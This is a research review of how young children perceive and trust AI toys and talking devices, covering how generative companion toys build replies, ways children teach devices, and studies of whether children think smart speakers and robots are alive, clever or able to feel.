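# Young children and AI toys: what playing with and teaching AI devices does to their attitudes, trust and sense of safety

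## What are AI toys and teachable devices, and how do researchers measure what children think of them?

An AI toy is a physical toy that uses artificial intelligence to respond to a child, usually by voice. The newest are soft toys that run on a chatbot and will talk about almost anything a child brings up. Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families, reviewed toys designed for children aged 3 to 12 in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). A teachable device is one whose behaviour a child can change by giving it rules, labelled examples or a description of a character. Children who talk to or train such devices form views about what the devices are, how clever they are and whether to trust them, at an age when they are still working out what separates a machine from a living thing.

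Toys with chatbots in them are recent, and most research on children and talking machines predates them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from devices that are not toys or that work quite differently from the toys now on sale.

### From smart speakers to generative toys

A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Alexa or Google Home, is a voice-controlled household device that answers questions, plays music and tells jokes. It is often a plain cylinder. A social robot interacts through speech, gaze, expression or gesture. Jibo, for example, talks and takes pictures, while Cozmo, a small wheeled robot toy, has a garbled voice but shows moods with its lit-up eyes. In *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?*, Druga, Breazeal and colleagues (2017) let children aged 3 to 10 play with Alexa, Google Home, Cozmo and Julie, a chatbot app on a tablet. Many later studies use a similar mix of devices.

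Scripted talking toys look more like today's AI toys. The best-documented is Hello Barbie, which Mattel planned to release at the end of 2015. For *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*, Vlahos (2015) watched the doll's writers at work. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software turned it into text and searched it for keywords. If Barbie had asked "how are you?", then "good", "fine" and dozens of similar answers led to one reply, and "bad" led to another. When nothing matched, the doll played an all-purpose line such as "Really? No way!" The writers also flagged important questions, and the software stored a child's answers to those and brought them up days or weeks later. Writers composed every line the doll spoke, and an actor recorded it in advance. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues,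 2026) puts the total at more than 8,000 lines.

A generative AI toy composes its replies during the conversation using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces a reply by predicting likely next words. Gabbo, Grem and Grok, three soft toys from the company Curio, work this way. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such toys by their open-ended spoken dialogue, memory from one conversation to the next, and replies that fit the individual child. The models resemble those in chatbots for adults, and the toys have the same faults, including false statements and unsuitable content. Nobody can vet Gabbo's lines in advance, the way Mattel could vet Barbie's, because the model composes them in response to what the child says.

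### How a generative toy produces a reply

*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes a research prototype of a companion toy and prints its instructions in full, so we can follow how it handles one turn of conversation. For example, a child might say, "I rode a horse today."

A microphone picks up the sound. Some toys record only while the child presses a button, and others record more freely. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* reports that when the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four devices, one recorded constantly and another kept recording for ten seconds after the speaker had stopped. Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. The system works only with that text, so if the software transcribes "horse" as "house", the toy will answer about a house. Toys on sale generally need an internet connection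 to do this processing. Gupta and Hsu designed their prototype to do everything on the device, partly so that children's conversations don't have to leave it.

Next the software assembles a prompt, the text that the language model will continue. The prototype's prompt begins, "You are Hanna, an AI companion to a child." Gupta and Hsu then instruct the model, in ordinary English, to give warm, simple replies of no more than two sentences, ask only one question at a time, and be honest when it does not know something. Their safety rules exclude inappropriate, scary, violent or upsetting topics and advice about dangerous activities. If a child raises something unsafe, the model should steer the conversation back towards play. Below the rules, the software adds what it has stored about this child, the most recent exchanges, and the new sentence about the horse. The model predicts what should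 come next, and that prediction is Hanna's reply. Hanna is only this text and the model's continuation of it, so the same model would play a pirate or a maths tutor if the prompt opened differently.

Written instructions influence a model's replies but do not guarantee them. When Hanna first meets a child, for example, the model has to find out the child's name, age and gender, but it sometimes asked again for a detail the child had already given. Manufacturers therefore add other safeguards, such as filters, which are separate checks that block or replace unsuitable text before the toy speaks it. Common Sense Media argues that such safety layers leave gaps when companies add them to a model already trained on adult content.

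A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud. Hanna's prompt forbids asterisks and stage directions because the synthesiser would read them out too. The whole process takes time, whereas English speakers answer one another after about a quarter of a second on average, according to earlier research cited by Gupta and Hsu. Their small computer could begin a reply within about two seconds only if the prompt stayed under roughly 1,000 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

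The last part of the system is a companion app for parents, which may offer time limits, content settings and a record of what the child and the toy said. Grem and another toy, Bondu, provide written transcripts, but the robot Miko 3 does not. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), Curio called its guardrails "meticulously designed" and encouraged parents to monitor conversations through its app.

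### Three ways to teach a device

The simplest way for a child to teach a device is to give it rules. PopBots, a robot kit for preschoolers, includes a game of rock, paper, scissors that works this way. If the child enters that rock beats scissors, the robot applies that rule in every round. If the child enters the opposite, the robot applies that instead.

A child can also teach a device by giving it labelled examples instead of stating a rule. The child sorts pictures of some foods into a healthy and an unhealthy group, and the device places each new food in the group it most resembles. Engineers call this supervised machine learning. The device can make mistakes the child did not foresee. For example, if many of the unhealthy foods were red, it may classify a tomato as unhealthy.

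A child can also describe a character. Xiao and colleagues built a system for this called ToyTalk and tried it with 76 children aged 7 to 9. Each child uploaded a photograph of a familiar toy and answered questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?" The software copied the answers about purpose, personality, tone and rules into the system prompt, which is also where Gupta and Hsu defined Hanna. The toy itself was unchanged, and a school computer spoke for it. Of the three methods, this one gives the child the most choice but the least exact control, because the model makes up whatever the description leaves out and may not follow what it includes. Druga, Vu and colleagues (2019) noticed a similar trade-off with voice commands in *Inclusive AI literacy for kids around the world*. Voice commands make a device easier for a child to control, but they make it harder to find out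 why something went wrong.

Teaching differs from the memory that many generative toys have, though both can end up as text in the same prompt. When a child stops talking to Hanna, the model extracts the child's name, age and gender, a personality sketch and a list of memories from the conversation. In later conversations, the software looks for stored memories that resemble what the child is saying and adds the closest ones to the prompt. To discard unused memories, it calculates how well each one is retained as R = e^(−t/S), where t is the number of days since the memory was last used and S is a strength that starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. It deletes any memory whose R falls below a set threshold. After three days without use, R is 0.05 for a memory that has never been retrieved and 0.55 for one that has been retrieved four times.

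A child who mentions a horse may therefore hear about it again the next week. But the child doesn't choose what the toy stores, and Hanna's character and rules stay as the adults wrote them. The memory is also unreliable. Gupta and Hsu tested it on conversations in which a second AI model simulated the child, and a third model scored the results. About 77% of the stored information was correct, and the toy scored 44% on specific questions about earlier conversations.

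### Asking children what they think

Several of the studies use questions derived from Godspeed, a questionnaire for adults. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) proposed its five short scales in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*. For each item, the respondent marks a point from 1 to 5 between two opposite words.

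| Scale | What it covers | Items | Sample word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Whether the robot seems human | 5 | machinelike / humanlike; unconscious / conscious |
| Animacy | Whether it seems alive | 6 | dead / alive; mechanical / organic |
| Likeability | Whether it makes a pleasant impression | 5 | unfriendly / friendly; awful / nice |
| Perceived intelligence | How clever it seems, whatever it can really do | 5 | ignorant / knowledgeable; foolish / sensible |
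| Perceived safety | How safe and at ease the respondent feels | 3 | anxious / relaxed; agitated / calm |

Bartneck and colleagues advise researchers to use the scores to compare robots with one another, not as absolute values. They report that the items within each scale tend to agree, which is a sign of reliability but does not establish that the items measure the right thing. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an expert review of questionnaires about robots, gives the development of the scales a low rating of 23% and finds no analysis of whether the 24 items fall into five groups.

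Three-year-olds cannot use such a form, because most cannot read and "incompetent / competent" means little to them even when an adult reads it out. Turning the items into yes-no questions creates a different problem. In four experiments with children aged 2 to 5, *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* found that two-year-olds tended to say yes whatever the question, while three-year-olds gave mixed results. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias on questions they understood but tended to say no to questions they did not, so even a five-year-old's "no" to "is the robot conscious?" may mean only that the child didn't know the word.

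The monster game avoids some of these problems because the child doesn't have to respond to an adult's statement or understand a five-point scale. Druga and colleagues adapted it in 2017 from an earlier study of children and robots. Two monsters state opposing beliefs about the device. For instance, one says it is smarter than the child and the other says it is not. The child then puts a sticker nearer to the monster he or she agrees with. The ten questions, adapted from Bartneck's, cover trust, intelligence, identity, personality and engagement. In the 2019 version, for children aged 7 to 12, Druga and colleagues began with a practice example and recorded each answer as one monster, the other, or neutral.

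A choice between two options can still mislead if young children favor the one they hear last. UCI News' *If asked the right way, toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019) describes an analysis of 534 "or" questions in recorded family conversations. Two-year-olds picked the second option 64% of the time, while three- and four-year-olds picked it 50% of the time, the rate expected if order made no difference. As far as order bias goes, the monster game should therefore be roughly usable from age three, though researchers would be wise to vary which monster speaks first.

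It also draws on a child's theory of mind, the ability to grasp that others can know or believe different things. In a standard test, an adult shows a child a Band-Aid box, opens it to reveal a toy pig, and closes it again. The adult then asks what a boy who has never looked inside will think is in the box. A child who answers "Band-Aids" understands that the boy's belief is false, but younger children often answer "a pig". An analysis of 178 studies of false belief, which Druga and colleagues cite, found that this ability usually appears between ages 3 and 5. Theory of mind affects how a child understands a machine that seems to know and want things, and it may affect whether the child can follow a game about two monsters who disagree.

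Children's attention also limits these studies. Four of the 26 children in the 2017 study did not finish because they could not stay focused. Some of the study's percentages are based on about five children, so a single sticker can change a result by 20 percentage points.

Researchers can also watch what children do. Bartneck and colleagues considered behaviour more reliable than questionnaires, but they noted that it is laborious to score and doesn't reveal feelings a person does not show. A Cambridge study of Gabbo with children up to age five combined structured observation of play with a survey and focus groups of early-years educators, according to Christ's College, Cambridge. Xiao and colleagues analysed logs of 5,405 messages between children and their toys.

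### Feeling safe and being safe

Perceived safety is how much danger a person senses from a device and how comfortable the person feels with it. Bartneck and colleagues distinguished it from the safety that engineers build into a robot. They tested their three word pairs on 16 people who watched an industrial robot arm move at different speeds. The faster it moved, the less relaxed people felt (a correlation of −0.53) and the more surprised (0.70). These results give the scale some support as a measure of unease about a heavy moving machine, but a soft toy poses little danger of that sort. Druga and colleagues do not list safety among the topics the monster game covers, and the closest topic they list is trust.

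Tested safety is how safe a toy proves to be when examiners check its replies, data handling and safeguards. Common Sense Media, for example, judged 27% of the replies it collected from three toys inappropriate for children. Children cannot detect most of the problems these tests look for. A four-year-old may feel calm while a toy gives bad advice or sends a recording to a server, and a questionnaire about feelings would record only that the child was calm.

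## Do young children think a talking device is alive, clever or able to feel?

Most children do not say that a talking device is human, but many say that it is clever. They disagree about whether it can think for itself or feel, and younger children are generally more likely to say it can. It is hard to tell what they mean by this, because preschoolers also say that a stuffed dog can feel happy.

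### Alexa and a vacuum cleaner

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines* (*Developmental Psychology*), interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11, most of them at a science museum or a lab in a small American city. Each child watched clips of about 20 seconds. In one, Alexa answered a man's questions, and in another a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, steered around a bedroom. A third clip showed a humanoid robot for comparison. After each clip, an interviewer asked questions such as whether the device could think, get upset or feel pain. A child who said yes then chose "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot". Answers were scored from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot".

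The researchers found three groups of questions whose answers tended to rise and fall together. The groups covered experiences such as hunger, pain and fear, having a mind, and how people should treat the device. Alexa averaged 1.06 on the mind questions and the Roomba averaged 0.66. Both scored low on experiences, with no reliable difference between them. For Alexa, answers about getting upset and having feelings went together with answers about thinking, not with those about hunger or pain, so children who thought it had emotions did not necessarily think it had bodily sensations.

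Children gave Alexa an average rating of 1.06, which is closer to "a little bit" than to the "high marks" for thinking and emotion that Duke's press release reported. Neuroscience News carried the release as *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter Than Roomba, but Say Both Deserve Kindness*.

Children felt more strongly about hitting and shouting. On a similar scale, from 0 ("okay") to 3 ("not okay a lot"), they rated treating Alexa this way 1.95 on average, and the Roomba 1.84. But a child can object to hitting a machine without believing that it feels anything. One 10-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that shouting might break the microphone sensors, while another said "the robot will actually feel really sad."

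All three scores fell with age. The mind score dropped by about 0.16 points a year, which would put Alexa at roughly 1.6 for a four-year-old and 0.5 for an eleven-year-old. The score for hitting and shouting dropped by 0.14 a year. Older children were more likely to think a device has to do what someone programmed it to do. When the interviewer described Alexa saying something that made a person cry, 79% of the children thought Alexa could have chosen not to say it. This was the clear majority view until about age 10.

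Children rated both devices as more like a computer than a person, and their ratings hardly changed with age. On a scale from 0 (very like a computer) to 5 (very like a person), they placed Alexa at 1.07 and the Roomba at 0.95. The four-year-olds therefore saw Alexa as a computer-like thing that could do more of what people do, not as a person.

Flanagan and colleagues warn that some of the younger children may have tended to say yes. That cannot explain the whole age trend, since the trend also appeared in questions that offered a choice, such as "okay or not okay". The sample is a more serious limit, because most of the children were white and 91% had a main caregiver with a college degree. The children also judged the devices from short clips, without a conversation. The number of kinds of device a child had used made no detectable difference, but parents did not report how often the child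 used them.

### Children who have a smart speaker at home

Familiarity with smart speakers does not remove children's uncertainty about them. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, collected questionnaires from 166 pupils at two Scottish primary schools in autumn 2022, and 92% of the pupils had a smart speaker at home. (The University of Edinburgh's summary, *Children may overestimate smart speakers' abilities*, gives 93%.) The questionnaires went to pupils aged 8 to 11, although the university's summary describes the 166 as aged 6 to 11. Children under 8 took part only in the group interviews, where they made up two of the 28 pupils.

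Asked to classify technology like Alexa, 82% of the pupils chose "artificial intelligence", 15% an object and 1% a human. Their views of what it could do were much less settled:

| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe or unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Does it always give correct information? | 35% | 44% | 21% |
| Can it make decisions? | 33% | 40% | 27% |
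| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The university reported that about two out of three pupils thought the devices might have feelings or make decisions. That figure includes both "yes" and "maybe" answers, and a child who answers "maybe" may have no view. Answers also depended on the wording of the question. A third of the pupils said a smart speaker could make decisions, but only 13% said it chose to do things, which means nearly the same.

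The interviews give some idea of the reasons for the children's answers. Children often used "smart" to mean having quick access to many facts, and they were right that Alexa is smart in that sense. One older boy credited Alexa's designers and coders instead. Another child said that Alexa did not think for itself because people at computers listened to the questions and typed the replies. In the questionnaire, that child's "no" would have looked like an accurate understanding of the machine.

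Differences by age were less regular than in the American study. Eight-year-olds were somewhat more likely than the whole group to say that Alexa is always correct (40%), but eleven-year-olds were the most likely to call it smart. Published accounts conflict on which ages were more likely to think a smart speaker might feel left out of a conversation. Andries and Robertson write that younger children were, whereas Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings* gives 38% for eight-year-olds and 73% for eleven-year-olds. Madeline Reinecke, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Live Science that such overestimates were probably "relatively harmless" for children's development, though she wanted children to think critically about where a device's information comes from.

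Most pupils (62%) trusted their smart speaker less than a friend, while 28% trusted it as much and 9% trusted it more. Among the eight-year-olds, though, 49% trusted it as much as a friend and 13% trusted it more. Overall, 82% of pupils said they did not tell it secrets. One girl who did gave a practical reason: "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not." Other pupils feared that Alexa would pass a secret on to other Alexas until the whole world knew.

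The pupils cared about privacy, but they knew little about where their recordings went. Seventy-one per cent said they would be upset if strangers could hear everything they said to the speaker, and 34% if people at home could. In the interviews, children imagined hackers, burglars and a murderer listening in. They did not realise that family members may already be able to see the record of their requests, that the company's staff may have access to it, or that the outside companies whose services run on the speaker may receive some of their data. Several said that if others could listen, they would stop using the device or use it only for impersonal things such as the weather. Neither school was in a deprived area, and the researchers relied on what children said they did.

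These were all direct questions about feelings and thought, but children who have to describe AI in their own words seldom mention either. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026) surveyed 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 in Cyprus for *What Do Children Think About AI?* Fifty pupils defined AI as robots and 29 as digital devices. Only 12 called it smart, and 11 wrote that it thinks or acts like a human. Another 68 said they did not know what it was. When the pupils picked out examples of AI from eight pictures, 199 chose a robot, 172 a chatbot and 42 a landline telephone.

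The survey asked about AI in general, which is more abstract than a speaker at home. When asked to draw AI, 77 of the pupils drew robots, mostly humanoid ones. Only seven of the 180 schools invited took part. Even so, the results suggest that many children have no settled opinion about machine minds until an adult asks for one.

### Between living things and objects

Some researchers think children hesitate because the questions use the wrong categories. The idea goes back to *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2004), a study of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold in the early 2000s. Eighty children, from just under three to just over six years old, played with AIBO and with a stuffed dog of about the same size while an interviewer asked questions such as "Can AIBO feel happy?" The researchers filmed the sessions and counted what the children did.

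| | Robot dog | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers attributing the quality** | | |
| Being alive | 25% | 20% |
| Biological properties, such as eating | 46% | 48% |
| Mental states, such as feeling happy | 66% | 64% |
| Friendship and company | 76% | 82% |
| Moral standing, such as not being hit | 63% | 67% |
| **Number of times children did this** | | |
| Showed affection | 294 | 310 |
| Explored or inspected it | 221 | 150 |
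| Startled or drew back | 143 | 1 |
| Tried to get a response | 683 | 180 |
| Handled it roughly | 39 | 184 |
| Made it move or "speak" themselves | 20 | 207 |

The children gave nearly the same answers about both dogs but behaved very differently with them. They threw and squashed the stuffed dog, barked for it and made it hop. They gave AIBO an instruction or held out a ball, then waited to see what it would do.

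Kahn and colleagues suggested that machines like AIBO might belong to a new category, alive in some respects and not in others. They compared the usual interview question to asking someone whether an orange object is red or yellow, when neither word is right and another is needed. The evidence for this idea is that the children behaved differently with AIBO and the stuffed dog. The interview results alone do not support it, since the children described both in the same mixed terms.

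Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, describe the evidence that would show children really have such a category. Children would attribute a mixture of living and non-living qualities to robots, and sincerely believe that robots have them. They would see robots as similar to people in function but different in structure, for example as intelligent in their own way. They would keep these views as they grew up, rather than outgrow them as mistakes. Children raised among lifelike machines would also think about these machines differently from earlier generations.

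There is good evidence that young children credit robots with some qualities of living things but not others. In earlier research that Severson and Carlson review, four-year-olds rarely gave a robot biological properties but did credit it with thoughts and emotions. Children with more experience of robots were less likely to call one alive and more likely to call it intelligent. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research on chatbots built on language models, describes a similar mixture in how children treat them, sometimes as a peer who deserves respect and sometimes as an object to order about.

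It is less clear whether such views last. In the study of Alexa and the Roomba, they declined steadily between ages 4 and 11, which counts against a permanent category. But Severson and Carlson cite a study in which 74% of 7- to 15-year-olds who played with a robot dog said it could have feelings, and the answers did not vary significantly with age. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023) argue that growing up with voice assistants may lead children to see robots as social agents of a unique kind. Testing that would require following several generations of children, which none of the studies here did.

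### Pretending, answering loosely or believing

A child who says that Alexa has feelings may be playing along. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) argue that people in general know a robot is a machine but treat it as the depiction of a character and pretend to be dealing with that character. The argument is especially plausible for young children, since about two-thirds of those aged 3 to 7 play with invisible companions, give objects personalities or act out characters, according to research cited by Severson and Carlson.

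They nevertheless see a reason to doubt that children treat robots this way. In pretend play the child decides what the toy is like and what it does, but a robot comes with a personality someone else gave it and acts on its own. The AIBO results fit this well, because the children animated the stuffed dog ten times as often as the robot. The children also startled at the robot, acted warily or drew back from it 143 times in all, and the startles, at least, were probably not pretend.

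This shows that the children played differently with the two dogs, but not that they believed AIBO had a mind. A child might jump back from any toy that suddenly moved, and the children were right to expect a response from AIBO, which was built to give one. A better comparison would use a toy that moves in the same way but that the child knows someone else is steering. Flanagan and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which children aged 5 and 7 attributed more emotion to an autonomous robot dog than to a remote-controlled one. If the children had only been pretending, there would have been less reason for the source of the movement to matter.

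The studies of smart speakers lack a comparison like the stuffed dog. Nearly two-thirds of the preschoolers' answers gave the dog mental states, so a "yes" about Alexa means little until the same child has answered the same question about something with no electronics in it. Flanagan and colleagues did compare devices, and children who credited a device with more of a mind were also more likely to say that it could have chosen not to cause harm. Careless replies would not produce that pattern. Some children appealed to experience, like the six-year-old who said that Alexa cannot get upset because "I tried it before". But the researchers did not ask about a doll or a toaster, and children can give consistent answers while pretending.

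The Scottish questionnaire is weaker evidence on this point. Many children were unsure, and the mismatch between their answers on "make decisions" and "choose to do things" suggests that some were answering loosely. The interviews are better evidence because several children treated the matter as an open factual question. Some reasoned that it was safer to be polite in case there was "someone inside".

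Brain measurements have not resolved the problem either. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) reports on children who made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. When alone with the chatbot, children who believed more strongly that it could see or hear showed more activity in a part of the front of the brain that people use to think about what others know or intend, so their stated beliefs were connected to how they dealt with it. But Severson and Carlson discuss a theory that imagining what a character feels may use the same mental process as working out what a real person feels. If so, the brain activity would fit pretence as well as belief.

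The most direct way to find out whether children are pretending would be to ask them. Severson and Carlson proposed having children sort robots, people and dolls into "pretend", "real" or both, and checking whether the children who engage most in pretend play also attribute most to robots. Rueben (2023) doubts that people can accurately report how they construe a robot, which would make even adults' answers incomplete. Teachable devices add a further difficulty because a child who has written a toy's personality has creative control that ordinary robots do not allow, and Severson and Carlson expected that building or controlling a robot could reintroduce pretence.

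## Does a voice, a body or a friendly description make a device seem cleverer?

Children credited Alexa with more of a mind than a Roomba, but one talks and the other drives around, so that comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Several researchers have isolated a single feature by changing only a robot's body, its voice or the way an adult introduces it. They have seldom asked children how clever the robot was. Instead, they asked whether it could think, whether it seemed like a person, or whether it was wrong to hit it. The most direct evidence about cleverness comes from the 2017 study of Alexa, Google Home, Cozmo and the Julie chatbot. Those devices differed in nearly every respect, but the children explained some of their answers.

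### Four devices at MIT

Druga and colleagues worked with 12 children aged 3 or 4 and 14 children aged 6 to 10. They put the children at random into groups of four or five, and each group played with one device for 15 minutes before moving on to another. After each device they played the monster game, which included a question about whether the device was smarter than they were:

| Age | Answer | Alexa | Google Home | Cozmo | Julie |
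|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | Smarter than me | 20% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| | Neutral | 20% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| | Not as smart as me | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 6–10 | Smarter than me | 100% | 43% | 20% | no data |
| | Neutral | 0% | 57% | 40% | no data |
| | Not as smart as me | 0% | 0% | 40% | no data |

The original table has only three figures in each row for the older children. The missing column is almost certainly Julie's. According to a note beneath the table, the researchers collected answers about Julie in only one session because the group was restless after playing with it.

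Most of these percentages rest on about five children, so the 20% of older children who thought Cozmo was smarter than they were would be one child. The 43% and 57% for Google Home fit three and four children out of seven. Even the difference between the two speakers is uncertain. If seven older children judged each speaker and both really seemed equally smart, a gap as wide as seven out of seven against three out of seven would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

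Druga and Williams called the same work an early pilot in a blog post, *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys*. They gave slightly different details there (27 children aged 4 to 10, and six devices, including a talking doll called My Friend Cayla) and wrote that most of the older children thought the devices were more intelligent than themselves. In the table, only 53% to 58% of the older children's answers were "smarter", depending on how many children judged Alexa, and more than half of those "smarter" answers were about Alexa. The pilot still attracted wide coverage, including articles in MIT Technology Review, the New York Times and Wired listed in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Stefania Druga on how kids can help teach us about AI* (2017).

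The three- and four-year-olds' answers are harder to interpret. All of them gave a neutral answer about Google Home, but that may be because they had trouble talking to the speakers and the chatbot.

### The children's own reasons

Older children often connected a device's intelligence with its access to information. Violet, aged 7, tested the two speakers with a question about sloths, a subject she knew a lot about. Google Home answered and Alexa didn't, so she decided that Google Home was "a little bit smarter". Mia, aged 9½, also asked about things she already knew. After a few questions, she concluded that Google Home was probably as smart as she was.

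These are sensible tests, and they don't depend on how a device looks. They also fit the Scottish pupils' idea of "smart" as quick access to facts. But Violet ranked Google Home above Alexa, the opposite of the overall result for her age group. If children judge a device by whether it can answer their favourite question, the ranking will depend on what they ask.

Two children, Gary and Larry, liked Cozmo best because it could move, and they thought it had feelings because it could make "confused eyes, angry eyes, happy eyes". The other devices had no eyes, arms or head, and one of the children described them as "just like a flat cylinder". Druga and colleagues concluded that Cozmo's eyes and movement led the children to believe it had feelings and intelligence, but the quoted remarks support only the claim about feelings. In the table, older children rated three devices for smartness, and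 Cozmo came last, behind two plain speakers.

Williams had expected Cozmo to be everyone's favourite, but noticed that many children, especially the younger ones, struggled to understand its facial expressions.

Mia separated liking a device from thinking it clever. She preferred Julie to Google Home because Julie was "more like a normal person" and had more feelings, whereas Google Home seemed like a know-it-all. Her favourite moment was a misunderstanding in which Julie said it didn't speak Chinese, Mia replied that she wasn't speaking Chinese, and Julie answered that it had sounded like it. The exchange was poor evidence of intelligence, but Mia found it funny, and it was how she would have talked with a person.

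The study provides less evidence about voices. Williams noted that the children found Alexa's voice nicer than Google Home's because it had more energy, although Williams thought Google Home's sounded more human. All the older children who rated Alexa said it was smarter than they were. Its lively voice may have helped, but it may equally have answered more of their questions that day. The devices differed in voice, shape and abilities all at once, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

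### The same character with and without a body

Comparing a robot with an animated version of it on a screen can isolate the effect of having a body. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) made this comparison at the University of Washington with 120 children, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15. In each age group, 30 children met a small commercial humanoid robot and 30 met an equivalent virtual agent. At the end of the session, someone secretly working with the researchers hit the robot or the virtual agent with a book, and an interviewer then asked the child about it.

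Shen counted children as believing that people had a moral obligation not to do this only if they said it was not all right, said it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and gave a moral reason, such as harm or unfairness to the robot. In an earlier study that Shen describes, 54% of children aged 9 to 15 thought it was not all right to shut a robot called Robovie in a closet against its objections, but only 31% met all three conditions.

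Most of Shen's participants judged that hitting the robot violated a moral obligation, and they were significantly more likely to say so about the robot than about the virtual agent. The younger group was more likely to object in both cases. Shen's comparison settled a point that separate studies had left unclear. In another experiment, 90% of 8- and 9-year-olds objected when a researcher called an on-screen character stupid. Children seemed much more likely to object to mistreatment of that character than of Robovie, but the experiment had younger participants and did not require a moral reason.

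A body therefore changes how children think people should treat a machine, but that doesn't mean it makes the machine seem cleverer. A child can object to someone hitting a kitten without thinking that kittens are clever. The choice of a book may also have favoured the robot, because a blow can break a robot but can't reach a figure on a screen.

The evidence Shen reviews on judgements closer to cleverness comes from adults. In an experiment by Wainer and colleagues, adults did a puzzle with either a physical robot or an on-screen simulation of it. The participants found the physical robot more helpful and more perceptive of its surroundings. Four-year-olds might not agree, because children's reactions to robot bodies seem to change with age.

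### A more human-looking body

*A Robot Is Not Worth Another* compared two humanoid robots, NAO, which looks more like a small person, and Robovie, which looks more mechanical. Children aged 5, 7 and 9 said which mental states each robot had. The seven- and nine-year-olds attributed more mental states to NAO than to Robovie. The five-year-olds attributed more to robots than the older children did, and the type of robot made no difference to their answers.

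Very young children may not yet have a clear enough idea of a robot for its shape to matter. Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023), in *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, asked 3- and 5-year-olds whether various things, including the humanoid robot NAO and the non-humanoid Dash, had biological or mechanical parts inside. Both age groups correctly said that an animal had biological parts and an ordinary artefact had mechanical ones, but the 3-year-olds seemed confused about the robots.

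If this pattern holds for toys, a face and limbs would have little effect on what preschoolers think of a toy's mind, and more effect on what seven-year-olds think. However, soft toys may influence children's opinions differently from humanoid robots. A cuddly body can make children expect less of a toy, as with the child who found it odd that a soft toy knew its times tables.

Whether a robot seems like a person depends on more than its body. In the experiments reported in *The Minds That Matter*, all the robots had the same humanoid body but different mental capacities, which the researchers grouped as "Mind", "Heart" and "Body". Having any one of the three made children rate a robot as more similar to themselves, by the same amount in each case. The paper suggests that a robot's perceived mind, rather than its body, may be what makes children ready to see it as human-like. The role of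 the perceived mind is well supported, but the experiments could not test whether the body also matters, because it never varied.

### Changing the voice

Voice has received less attention in research with children, and the results are mixed. For *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot*, an actress recorded a robot's lines twice, once in a friendly voice with rising and falling pitch and once in a flat, machine-like tone. The voice made no apparent difference to whether young children helped the robot or saw it as animate. The researchers thought the children might already have seen the robot as animate before the test began, so a friendlier voice would have had little further effect. They also cite work in which 8- and 9-year-olds responded more positively to an emotionally expressive robot, so age may matter too.

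*Talking body* varied an agent's body and voice, but it did not study children. How human-like the agent seemed was the only measure that both body and voice significantly affected. An older text-to-speech voice seemed less human than the other two voices, but whether those two differed from each other depended on the statistical test. Toys now on sale can use far better synthetic voices than Julie had in 2017, so what children said about voices then may not apply to current toys.

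The experiment closest to today's toys is by Xu, Thomas and colleagues, who asked in 2025 what makes children perceive minds in generative AI. Xiao and colleagues report that both speech and embodiment shaped how children perceived a generative AI partner. This is some experimental evidence that voice and body matter for the kind of system inside Gabbo or Grem. But it concerns whether children perceive a mind, and a child may perceive a mind in something without thinking it clever, as most children would with a baby.

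### Introducing a robot as a friend

Manufacturers usually present AI toys as friends. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016) tested whether this kind of presentation, called framing, influences children aged 3 to 7. An adult introduced 22 children in the Boston area to Tega, a fluffy robot, and then left. In the social condition the adult spoke of Tega as a friend, saying, for example, "You two are going to play a game together." In the machine condition the adult called it "the robot" and said "You are going to play a game with it."

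The rest of the session was the same for both groups. A researcher operated Tega from a distance without knowing which introduction the child had heard. Tega introduced itself, asked the child's favourite colour, and joined the child in looking at funny pictures, such as one of a giraffe in a dining room. The two then sorted objects by colour, size and shape.

The introduction had no detectable effect on what the children said about Tega. Across the groups, 74% said the robot could think, 94% said it could be their friend, and all of them said it could be happy. Their answers also did not change between the interviews before and after the game. These were yes-no questions, which have problems at this age. With about 11 children in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

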